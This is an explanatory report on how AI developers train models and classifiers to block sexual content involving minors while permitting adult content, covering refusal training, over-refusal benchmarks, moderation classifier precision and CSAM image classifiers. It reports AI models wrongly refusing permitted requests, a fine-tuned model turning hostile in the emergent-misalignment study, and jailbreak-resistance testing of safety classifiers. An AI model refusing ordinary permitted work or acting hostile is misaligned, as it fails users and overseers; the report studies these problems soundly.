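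Comparisons can teach matters of degree, such as how to decline without lecturing, which single examples convey poorly. But the reward model also learns the annotators' habits. If they choose a refusal whenever a request makes them uneasy, the chatbot learns to refuse such requests.

Rule-based rewards replace some of those human judgements with explicit checks. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke the desired behaviour into small statements that a language model could check, such as whether a reply contained an apology or sounded judgemental. They combined the results into a score and added it to the ordinary reward for helpfulness. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that balanced avoiding unsafe answers against avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline using human feedback. A developer can also change the rules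 without collecting new comparisons. However, the checks depend on the accuracy of the model that applies them, which may misjudge a character's age just as a classifier would.

A model can also learn to reason about the policy itself. In OpenAI's version, which Guan and colleagues called deliberative alignment in a 2024 paper, a model first writes out its reasoning with the relevant policy in its prompt. The developer then trains on that reasoning and the final answers but removes the policy text from the prompts, so the model has to recall the rules. In a further stage, a grader that can see the policy scores new answers. The trained model can work out that a high-school freshman is a minor, and that the rule therefore applies, even if no training example used that phrase. It still can't determine a character's age if the story gives no indication of it.

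According to OpenAI, training a model either to help fully or to refuse makes it brittle when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI's more recent method, "safe completions", grades the answer instead of the user and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within policy. In the accompanying research paper, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an answer that scores zero for safety earns nothing. With invented numbers, a detailed but forbidden answer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and a careful partial answer 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

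OpenAI developed this method mainly for subjects such as biology, where a general explanation can be safe even when a detailed protocol would be dangerous. It suits ordinary erotica fairly well, because a model can write the romance and leave out the explicit part. Sexual content involving a minor has no acceptable milder version, so the best available answer is a refusal, perhaps with an offer to discuss the subject factually. The method also has not improved results in every category. In one test, OpenAI's faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexual exploitation, although reviewers judged the violations to be of low severity.

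### Why the boundary stays blurred

Each of these methods adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model so that it behaves well on the training examples. The model then treats new requests according to how they resemble those examples, rather than by looking up a rule. Suppose the refused examples all involve school pupils and the permitted ones all involve couples in their thirties. A love story about two 19-year-old students resembles the permitted examples because the characters are adults, and the refused ones because it has a student setting. The model may accept or refuse the request, and small changes in wording can change the result.

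The obvious remedy is to train the model on pairs of examples that differ only in the deciding fact, which works reasonably well for many subjects. For child abuse material, the law and concern for staff limit which examples developers can collect or create, so training data is likely to be scarcest near the boundary between allowed and prohibited content, where it matters most. The finished model also has no adjustable refusal threshold, so changing how often it refuses usually requires retraining it or changing its standing instructions.

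Over-refusal is the easier of the two errors to study because the test prompts are harmless. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused about another 22%, evidently because it had learned to react to certain words more than to whether a request was harmful.

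Newer models handle most of those prompts easily, and researchers have built larger tests. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories, one of them sexual content. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between rejecting harmful prompts and rejecting harmless ones was nearly 0.9, so much of the stricter models' apparent safety came from refusing more of everything. The correlation does not prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues found persistent over-refusal in 29 models using FalseReject, their 2025 dataset covering 44 categories, but training on the dataset reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe overall. Scores on such tests are a poor guide to how well a model follows a specific adult-content rule, since a prompt that one company's policy allows may break another's.

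The opposite error, answering when the model should refuse, tends to become more common as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation continued. It was writing about users in distress, but the same problem can occur in long stories. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes newer multi-turn tests, which the company made harder because its older test had become too easy to be informative.

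Refusals are harder to get right in fiction for a related reason. A useful writing assistant has to portray cruelty and crime without treating a scene as a real request for help. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* (2023) that safety training fails partly because it competes with other goals, such as following instructions, and partly because it covers fewer situations than the model's general training does. Both explanations fit fiction, since the model has a strong tendency to continue a story consistently and refusal examples cover only a small part of what a story can contain. A rule that applies "whether fictional or real", as OpenAI's does for minors, therefore requires the model to depart from a habit that is right in nearly all other creative writing.

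### Whether loosening one rule loosens others

Permitting adult content means training a model to do something it used to refuse, and that training could also change its other behavior. The best-known warning is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of replies containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as what it thought about humans and AI. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

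In their most relevant control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a class on security, and the broader change did not appear. The model seems to have learned from what the behaviour implied about whoever produced it, and secretly harming a user suggests bad character more generally. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found internal patterns associated with a "toxic persona" that became more active in models affected this way. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the effect.

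Lawful fiction that an adult has asked for implies nothing malicious, so these results give little reason to expect that a model trained on it will become hostile. But none of these experiments trained a model on such fiction, and the control case shows that the details of a dataset matter. A dataset that mixed consensual scenes with degrading or exploitative ones might carry a different implication, though this is a guess.

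A milder spillover seems more likely. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary, harmless data could unintentionally weaken a language model's refusals. Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar effect in image generation when further training on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised their cleanest model's unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in each of 13 open language models, refusals of many different harmful requests depended largely on one direction in the model's internal activity. If that holds for a given model, training it to stop refusing erotica could weaken its other refusals, unless the same training includes enough examples of what it must still refuse.

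The models behind OpenAI's shelved adult mode reportedly also produced content involving incest and bestiality, categories close to the permitted material. Resemblance between the categories, or unwanted items in the training data, could explain this without any change in the models' general character. A developer can check for spillover into neighbouring and unrelated categories by running the same tests on both before and after modifying a model.

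### What refusals added to GPT-4o's image generator

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) measures what refusal training adds when classifiers are already in place. It accompanied the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI tested the system first with only its filters, which block suspicious prompts and finished images, and then with the chat model also able to refuse before image generation began.

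The not_unsafe score is the share of results that do not break OpenAI's policy. The not_overrefuse score falls when the system refuses requests that the policy allows. Higher is better for both.

| Test prompts | not_unsafe, filters only | not_unsafe, with chat refusals | not_overrefuse, filters only | not_overrefuse, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
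| Machine-written probes | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Based on real-world use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Erotic content, human-curated | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Erotic content, machine-written | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.875 | 0.859 |

On the machine-written probes, chat refusals cut violations by about a fifth, from 31 to 25 per 1,000, while wrongful refusals rose by about two-thirds, from 101 to 170 per 1,000. OpenAI does not say how many of the prompts were allowed and how many were forbidden. If the numbers were equal, the system wrongly refused between 11 and 12 more requests for each violation it prevented. For the prompts from outside testers, the same calculation gives about five.

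The results were much less alarming on real-world prompts, where chat refusals prevented 3 violations per 1,000 and added 3 wrongful refusals. The difference makes sense if most people's requests are far from borderline, since the probes were written to test each part of the policy and a blunt safeguard makes most of its mistakes on borderline requests. A company that judged its refusals by the probes alone would overestimate how much they annoy typical users. However, the real-world average doesn't show how refusals affect a novelist or an artist who makes borderline requests every day.

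For erotic content, the gain was very small. The machine-written set had 927 examples, so a rise from 0.990 to 0.992 amounts to about two images, and the rise in the human-curated set to about three out of 364. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The filters already did nearly all the blocking, but even without chat refusals, they wrongly blocked roughly a tenth of the permitted requests in these sets.

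Whether six fewer violations per 1,000 justify 69 more wrongful refusals depends on how serious those six are. The overall score counts a mildly indecent picture of an adult and an abusive image of a child as one violation each. Most people would accept many wrongful refusals to prevent the abusive image but few to prevent the indecent one. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, described the launch as part of a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to "a more precise approach". To judge whether later versions have become more precise, outsiders would need scores for both violations and over-refusal. The 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports how often unsafe images got past OpenAI's safeguards but gives no score for over-refusal.

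## Why text classifiers struggle with rare categories

Because refusal training leaves gaps, developers also run classifiers on users' messages and the model's replies. Narrow categories are hard to classify mainly because they are rare. Developers struggle to find enough training examples, and when almost every message is harmless, even an accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

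### How a developer builds a moderation classifier

OpenAI published its method for training a moderation model in 2022 and still describes the training of its current model in similar terms. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a taxonomy that divided sexual content into non-erotic material such as sex education, lawful erotica, sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, and sexual content involving minors. They then replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight separate scoring units, including one for sexual content as a whole and one for sexual content involving minors. The possibly illegal activities had no unit of their own, so the finished tool lost that distinction.

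Annotators labelled text from written instructions, and the team held regular sessions to settle unclear cases. The overall agreement rate is misleadingly high for rare categories, so auditors checked 20 items in each category. Ten were items that annotators had labelled as forbidden, which they checked for false alarms, and ten were items that the current model scored as more likely than not to be forbidden, which they checked for misses. To find further mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. A person then reviewed a sample of the items where the model and the label disagreed.

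Random sampling finds very few examples of a rare category. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.24% of items were sexual content involving minors, so 2,000 labelled items would contain about five. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model's scores help people choose what to label next. In each round of one experiment, the model scored 500,000 items and the team selected about 2,000. Some were random, some had high scores and some had scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Sexual content involving minors rose to 2.42% of the selected items, or about 48 in 2,000. At these rates, finding 1,000 examples would take about 41,000 labels instead of 417,000. However, if the model gives a forbidden item a score close to 0, only the random part of the sample can find it.

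The team filled some of the remaining gaps by asking GPT-3 to write examples for categories that had almost none and having people label them. The team also used templates to write contrasting sentences, in which the same insult applied either to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket. But the classifier got worse when the team added a large amount of machine-written text with automatic labels.

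When tested on real traffic, a classifier trained only on public data had an AUPRC of 0.592 for sexual content involving minors. AUPRC summarises a classifier's precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.779, and adding 60,000 labelled items from real traffic raised it to 0.911. Public datasets were a poor substitute for real traffic partly because their texts were much shorter.

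A classifier can also score well by learning a shortcut. An early version of Markov and colleagues' classifier treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful by itself, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. To find such shortcuts, they removed words from flagged texts one at a time for as long as the classifier remained confident. This shortened the texts from 722 characters to 16 on average. They judged about 97% of the remaining fragments to be unsafe, and they used new examples to correct the classifier's mistakes on some of the others.

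That check works less well for a narrow category inside an allowed one. It counts explicit words as unsafe, but they appear as often in lawful erotica as in forbidden material. A classifier that relied on them would pass the check without learning anything about age.

### How rarity lowers precision

Precision depends on the prevalence *p*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

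The numerator is the share of all messages that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all.

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages, of which 1 in 10,000 belongs to the narrow category. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 messages in the category. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 other messages, which is 99,990. Only 900 of the roughly 100,900 flags are correct, so precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer would open about 112 flagged messages, on average, to find one real case.

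To reach 50% precision, the classifier could raise no more than 900 false alarms, the same as its number of correct flags. Its false positive rate would have to be 900 / 9,999,000, or about 0.009%, which is more than a hundred times lower. Better recall would barely help, because precision would still be only 1% if the classifier caught all 1,000 forbidden messages.

This problem can go unnoticed when forbidden content is more common in the test set than in real traffic. If a tenth of the test items were forbidden, the same classifier would have a precision of 91%. At the 0.24% prevalence that OpenAI found in its traffic, precision would be about 18%. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence of forbidden content in the test set.

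Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured something close to this effect on Bluesky, a social network. They gave general-purpose AI models Bluesky's content policy and asked them to judge posts people had already labelled. On posts Bluesky had flagged, 83.7% of which were unsafe, the models they compared had a precision of 87% or 88%. On random posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe, precision ranged from 31% for GPT-5.6 to 55% for Gemini 3.5. Recall also fell, from at least 96% to between 58% and 67%, so rarity was not the only cause of the lower precision. The unsafe posts in the random sample were evidently harder to recognise, though the recall figures are rough because there were only 27 such posts.

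### When harmless messages resemble forbidden ones

The formula uses a single false positive rate, but most false positives are messages that resemble the forbidden ones. A classifier for sexual content involving minors might flag a love scene between two university students, for example, but will almost never flag a recipe.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of lawful adult scenes and 0.005% of other harmless messages. If none of the 10 million messages were adult scenes, it would raise about 500 false alarms and make 900 correct flags, for a precision of 64%. If 5% of the messages were lawful adult scenes, the same classifier would raise about 10,500 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 8%. The extra false alarms would not matter under a total ban on adult scenes, which would block those messages anyway, but a service that allows such scenes will probably receive more requests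 for them.

The Bluesky figures suggest that how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless messages can depend heavily on which messages it is given. They imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless posts in the random sample. It wrongly flagged between 11% and 12% of the harmless posts that Majumdar and colleagues had chosen for their similarity to moderated ones. It also wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the 163 posts that Bluesky's own system had already labelled by mistake, though these are an extreme case. The study treated pornography itself as unsafe, so it did not test whether the model could distinguish sexual content involving adults from sexual content involving minors.

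### OpenAI's scores for sexual content and minors

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.950 for "sexual" and 0.872 for "sexual/minors" for its moderation model. The document is from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024. The tests used only text, drawn from public data. The table lists these scores alongside older and newer ones.

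| Model and test data | Measure | Sexual | Sexual/minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 model, public data | AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's 2022 experiment, real traffic | AUPRC | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Omni-moderation, 2024, public data | AUPRC | 0.950 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.2, public data | Recall | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public data | Recall | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, public data | Recall | 0.56 | 0.20 |
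| Qwen2.5 7B, public data | Recall | 0.87 | 0.31 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold. In 2024, the model separated sexual content from everything else better than it separated sexual content involving minors from everything else on this test data. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a classifier that assigned scores at random would get an AUPRC about equal to the category's share of the test set, so rarer categories have a lower baseline. In the 2022 experiment on real traffic, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.943 for sexual content and 0.911 for sexual content involving minors. On public data, the score for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.764 in 2022 to 0.872 in 2024, while the score for sexual content fell slightly.

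A developer cannot calculate from an AUPRC how many forbidden messages a given threshold would let through, or how many lawful ones it would block. The gap also does not show how often the model recognised a text as sexual but missed that it involved a minor, a mistake that matters most to a company that allows erotica.

Newer general-purpose models seem to make that mistake often. The recall figures in the table come from *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026), which tested four models on the dataset OpenAI released with its 2022 paper. GPT-5.2 found 94% of the sexual items but only 49% of those involving minors. When Zhang and colleagues merged all the unsafe categories into one, its recall was 97%, so it had probably put most of the items involving minors that it missed into another unsafe category. These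 recall figures are not comparable with AUPRC, because each comes from one set of decisions. All four models have since been superseded, and none had a moderation classifier's specialised training.

Omni-moderation is still OpenAI's general moderation model for developers, and OpenAI advises them to treat its scores as signals, not automatic decisions. The "sexual/minors" category covers only text, so the model returns 0 for it when a developer sends only an image. Someone could easily take that 0 to mean the image is safe, but only OpenAI's separate CSAM classifier checks images for such content.

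### Classifiers that read a written policy

Training a dedicated classifier takes labelled examples, which developers lack for rare categories. A model that reads the policy as it classifies content, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, needs no such examples. In March 2026, OpenAI also released ready-made policies on teenagers' safety for developers to paste into the model's prompt (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

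OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports an F1 score of 82.9% for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on the 2022 moderation dataset. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. In a stricter internal test, models had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted only if every judgement was right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model.

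Recent results support OpenAI's concession that dedicated classifiers can still do better, at least when the classifier's training matches the policy. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their trained classifier with seven other models on their own benchmark, giving their policy to every model that could accept one. Their classifier had F1 scores of 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on assistants' replies, in both cases more than 10 points above gpt-oss-safeguard and the other specialised safety models. Those models also used two to three times as much computing power per item.

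DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, almost matched Iris on requests, with an F1 score of 88.5%, but it did much worse when false positives were limited. When Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of harmless items, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also loses many real violations. This is a serious weakness for a rare category, which requires a very low false positive rate. Even a 5% limit is far too loose. In the example of 10 million messages, it would allow about 500,000 false alarms for 786 correct flags.

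The comparison favoured Iris because its developers had trained it on the policy the benchmark tested. On public benchmarks they had filtered to fit the same policy, the best reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris. A trained classifier can also do very badly under someone else's policy. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta with built-in categories, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built on. Llama Guard still scored lower when it was given Bluesky's full policy.

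These F1 scores measure how well a model separates harmful items from harmless ones. A developer that allows erotica also needs the classifier to tell one sexual category from another, and training methods differ in how they handle this. For each harmful example, the Iris team marked at most one unrelated category as absent and ignored the rest. This kept the classifier from learning to give rare categories low scores merely because they were rare, but it also provided little direct training in telling similar categories apart.

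*Shieldstral* (2026) describes the opposite approach, using a small policy-reading model from the French company Mistral AI. The model answers a yes-or-no question about a text. In training, the developers paired the same text with two questions, one about its own category, where the correct answer was yes, and one about a neighbouring category, where it was no. They made about 4.4 million of these synthetic samples. In a test with new categories, the model reached an F1 of 91.3%. Language models also generated the test texts, and real messages are probably less tidy. The method also requires many unsafe texts in each category, which a developer cannot freely produce for sexual content involving minors.

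A model may not apply a rule even when the prompt states it. Zhang and colleagues asked four models to judge the same text under two rules, one about harmful intent and one about practical instructions for causing harm. When the rules called for different answers on a set of real chatbot conversations, the models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. Under the second rule, one model flagged a question about which piracy websites to avoid, although the question contained no instructions. The researchers derived the correct answers from another model's ratings, but human majorities agreed with those answers in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on the rule.

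More detailed policies help. In the Bluesky study, adding specific rules and exceptions to the prompt roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing the models past decisions instead of these rules was at best about as effective, and it made open-weight models more than six times slower. So for a narrow category, it seems worth describing similar but allowed content in as much detail as the forbidden content.

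Developers can combine the two types. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner should examine. In the example of 10 million messages, if the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated, a second classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would reduce the first one's flags to 810 correct ones and about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 45%. But the second classifier's false positive rate will be higher on harmless messages that the first has already wrongly flagged. If that rate were 20%, precision would be only 4%.

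### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

The most detailed public measurements of a narrow exclusion come from another field, chemistry and biology, where Anthropic wants its Claude models to answer ordinary questions but not to help anyone make weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers start with a written list of permitted and restricted content, the "constitution". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) had a language model write questions and answers for every item, then expanded the collection with translations and paraphrases. They trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the reply as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer midway.

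A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it, but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built an improved version for chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and under 5% with them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. As expected, the increase in refusals was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, which are closest to the forbidden category.

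*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less computing power. A very simple classifier called a linear probe reads the internal signals that the main model already produces as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, which judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. It needed 3.5% of the extra computing power used by the researchers' version of the older design. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, cites an estimate by Anthropic that the classifiers add roughly 1% to its computing costs.

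Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the older design. With only one weakness found, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also adjusted the rewards and questions between some rounds of testing.

These results show that a narrow exclusion can require little computation and rarely affect ordinary users, but they are less informative about adult content. Few people ask Claude about dangerous chemistry, so the average refusal rate could be low even if the rate among chemists were much higher. On a service that allows erotica, permitted content that resembles the forbidden category could be a large part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also counted a weakness as serious only if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, because making a weapon takes many steps,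 whereas a single sexual story about a child is already a complete failure. Even a false positive rate of 0.05% would be more than five times too high for 50% precision in the example of 10 million messages.

### Other languages, coded terms and long conversations

Classifiers usually work best in English, which supplies most of their training data. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that omni-moderation improved on its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. The new model's score was 6.4 times as high in Telugu and 5.6 times as high in Bengali, so the earlier model was very poor in both. The scores combined all categories, so they do not show how well the model detects sexual content involving minors in each language.

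Newer classifiers vary in their coverage of languages other than English. Ovalle and colleagues intend Iris only for English. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts custom policies and covers several languages as well as images, a combination that its developers say earlier systems lacked. OpenAI reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 84.4% in French and 60.2% in Yoruba on a translated general-knowledge exam. OpenAI cautions that the exam does not measure how well the model classifies content, but a model that handles a language poorly is unlikely to apply a subtle policy correctly in it.

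Translating text into English before classifying it can introduce errors in the words that determine its category. Vietnamese couples commonly address each other with words that also mean "older brother" and "younger sibling", so a literal translation of a love scene between unrelated adults could look like incest. English has a milder version of this problem, since adults call each other "baby" and "girl".

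Coded terms are words to which a group has given a private meaning, often to avoid detection. A trained classifier can't learn that meaning if it never appears in the training data. If a model instead reads a written policy, a moderator can add the term to the policy the same day. But many coded terms are also ordinary words. If one appeared in 0.1% of 10 million messages, flagging every use would produce 10,000 flags, nearly all of them wrong. The classifier therefore needs context, which a short message may not provide. Deliberate misspellings cause similar problems, and Markov and colleagues listed them among their classifier's weaknesses.

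In a long story, a classifier that reads one message at a time will miss a character's age if it was stated many messages earlier. If the classifier reread the whole conversation after each new message, it would read 5,050 messages, counting repeats, over a 100-message story instead of 100. Cunningham and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by storing and reusing the calculations for earlier text.

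Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about 2% of harmless conversations with 200 messages would have at least one false alarm. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so a novelist writing about young adults might see many false alarms while most users saw none.

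## Image classifiers for child sexual abuse material

A text classifier can sometimes use a character's stated age, but images seldom include anyone's age. Developers also cannot gather training images the way they gather text, because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. Services usually run a classifier only on images that hash matching has not already caught.

### Matching known images

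Hash lists come from organizations such as NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose staff are legally allowed to view the material. They confirm that an image shows abuse, compute its hash (a digital fingerprint) and share the hash with companies, which can then look for copies without holding the original.

Meta's PDQ, one of the hashing tools that OpenAI recommends to developers, reduces an image to 256 bits that describe its broad visual pattern. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their bits differ. A resized copy differs from the original at only a few positions, while two unrelated images differ at about 128. A service using PDQ sets a limit well below 128 and treats any pair with fewer differences than the limit as a match. According to Tech Policy Press, the dominant tool of this kind is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009.

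A match is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original. But the method finds only copies of known pictures, so it misses new photographs of abuse.

AI-generated images pose the same problem, because a generator can produce a different picture every time. NCMEC offers a list of known AI-generated abuse images, which lets a service catch copies of them but not new images from the same generator. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) distinguishes pictures of entirely synthetic people from harmless photographs of real children that someone has altered. In the second case, the original photograph would not be on a hash list either, because it was not abuse material.

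Thorn says AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM, so AI is only part of the reason for using classifiers. ROOST also points to new photographs that result from sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images.

### Direct and proxy classifiers

Developers have two main ways to recognise material that nobody has catalogued. They can train a classifier directly on confirmed abuse images, under legal arrangements with an authorised body. Or they can build a proxy, which combines a nudity detector with an age estimator and flags images with high scores for both nudity and the likely presence of a child. Both parts of the proxy can be trained on lawful pictures.

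The proxy misses an abuse image if either the nudity detector or the age estimator fails. Suppose the detector recognises 95% of abuse images and the estimator correctly places 90% of the children under 18. If the errors are independent, the proxy flags only 85.5% of the images. The earlier Tech Policy Press article explained that the proxy is especially likely to miss abuse in which the nudity is not explicit or the child's face is out of view. The proxy can also wrongly flag a baby in a bath or a clinical photograph, since both show a child without clothes.

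A proxy that combines a nudity detector with an age estimator works particularly poorly on a service that allows adult images. The nudity detector will flag every lawful nude, so the age estimator alone must separate permitted images from forbidden ones. If it wrongly places 2% of adults under 18, a million lawful adult images will produce 20,000 false alarms. The developer could flag only people who look much younger than 18, but the system would then miss many teenagers.

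A direct classifier can detect other signs of abuse, but it learns them from past cases and may perform poorly on kinds of images that were rare in those cases, such as drawings, AI-generated pictures or photographs of children from some ethnic groups. Few outsiders can examine the training images to find such gaps, whereas anyone with suitable lawful photographs can test an age estimator.

Operators of direct classifiers also have to consider how to process images without storing illegal ones. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier for images and video that Hive offers in collaboration with Thorn. Hive converts each file into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. It then permanently deletes the file and runs the classifier on the embedding alone.

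Customers have had little information for choosing between products. In April 2026, Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material, and Thorn's and Google's accounted for most of the use that platforms disclosed. An engineer typically could not find out whether a product was a direct or proxy classifier, let alone how often it missed AI-generated images. According to the article, some organisations gave up on such tools because they could not evaluate them.

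### OpenAI's model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own image classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs. ROOST calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presented the classifier as part of a package that also included new warnings for ChatGPT users and support for investigators.

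OpenAI's classifier detects CSAM directly. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate it on access-controlled data from past cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC also helped design it. The case data gave OpenAI examples it could not lawfully have collected itself, but also made the classifier dependent on what NCMEC's cases contained.

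OpenAI's (2026) card has sections on definitions, data handling and deduplication. Deduplication, the removal of repeated images, matters a great deal here because the same abuse images circulate for years. If copies of one picture were in both the training data and the test set, the classifier could score well by recognising the picture. The test would then be a poor measure of how the classifier handles new material, which is the reason to have one.

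Besides its main CSAM score, the classifier has a signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has one. Investigators could use the signal to help decide which images show a child who needs to be found, but they would have to be careful because an AI-altered photograph may also show a real child.

OpenAI's documentation says developers must call the new classifier in a separate request, whereas they can get the general moderation model's score together with a generated reply. It also tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the general model.

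### Which children the classifier misses

OpenAI first evaluated the classifier offline, on a fixed set of images with known labels. It reported results for photographs and AI-generated images, broken down by the estimated age, race and sex of the people shown. The racial gap described earlier, with recall of about 61.3% for abuse images of people tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, comes from this part of the card.

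Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 in the group tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups. It would therefore be about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image of a child tagged as Black.

This difference could easily go unnoticed in an overall figure. If 5% of the test images were tagged as Black and recall for the rest were 88%, overall recall would be 86.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the group was very small. Even with 100 images tagged as Black, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, less than half the smallest gap.

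The cause is less clear. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or those images may have differed from the others in quality or labelling. A developer could lower the threshold for the affected group, but the system would then have to guess each child's race, and false alarms would rise for families in that group. If the cause is too few images, more representative training data would be a better remedy, but OpenAI depends on other organisations to supply it.

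Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the labels are a crude way to study what the classifier responds to. They also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. No other developer has published comparable results, so nobody outside the companies can check this or tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than its competitors on this measure.

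The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST. One guess is that innocent pictures of undressed babies and toddlers are common, which may make abuse images harder to distinguish from family photos. Whatever the cause, the weakness matters because these children are the least able to report abuse themselves.

OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A developer could run it on individual frames, but the error rates would change. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless images and a service checked one frame per second, about 6% of harmless one-minute videos would have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to get the same score. Video frames are also often blurred, and a classifier trained on still photographs may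 be worse at recognising abuse in them.

### From the test set to live traffic

According to the card, precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. As with text, the main reason is that forbidden items are much rarer in real traffic.

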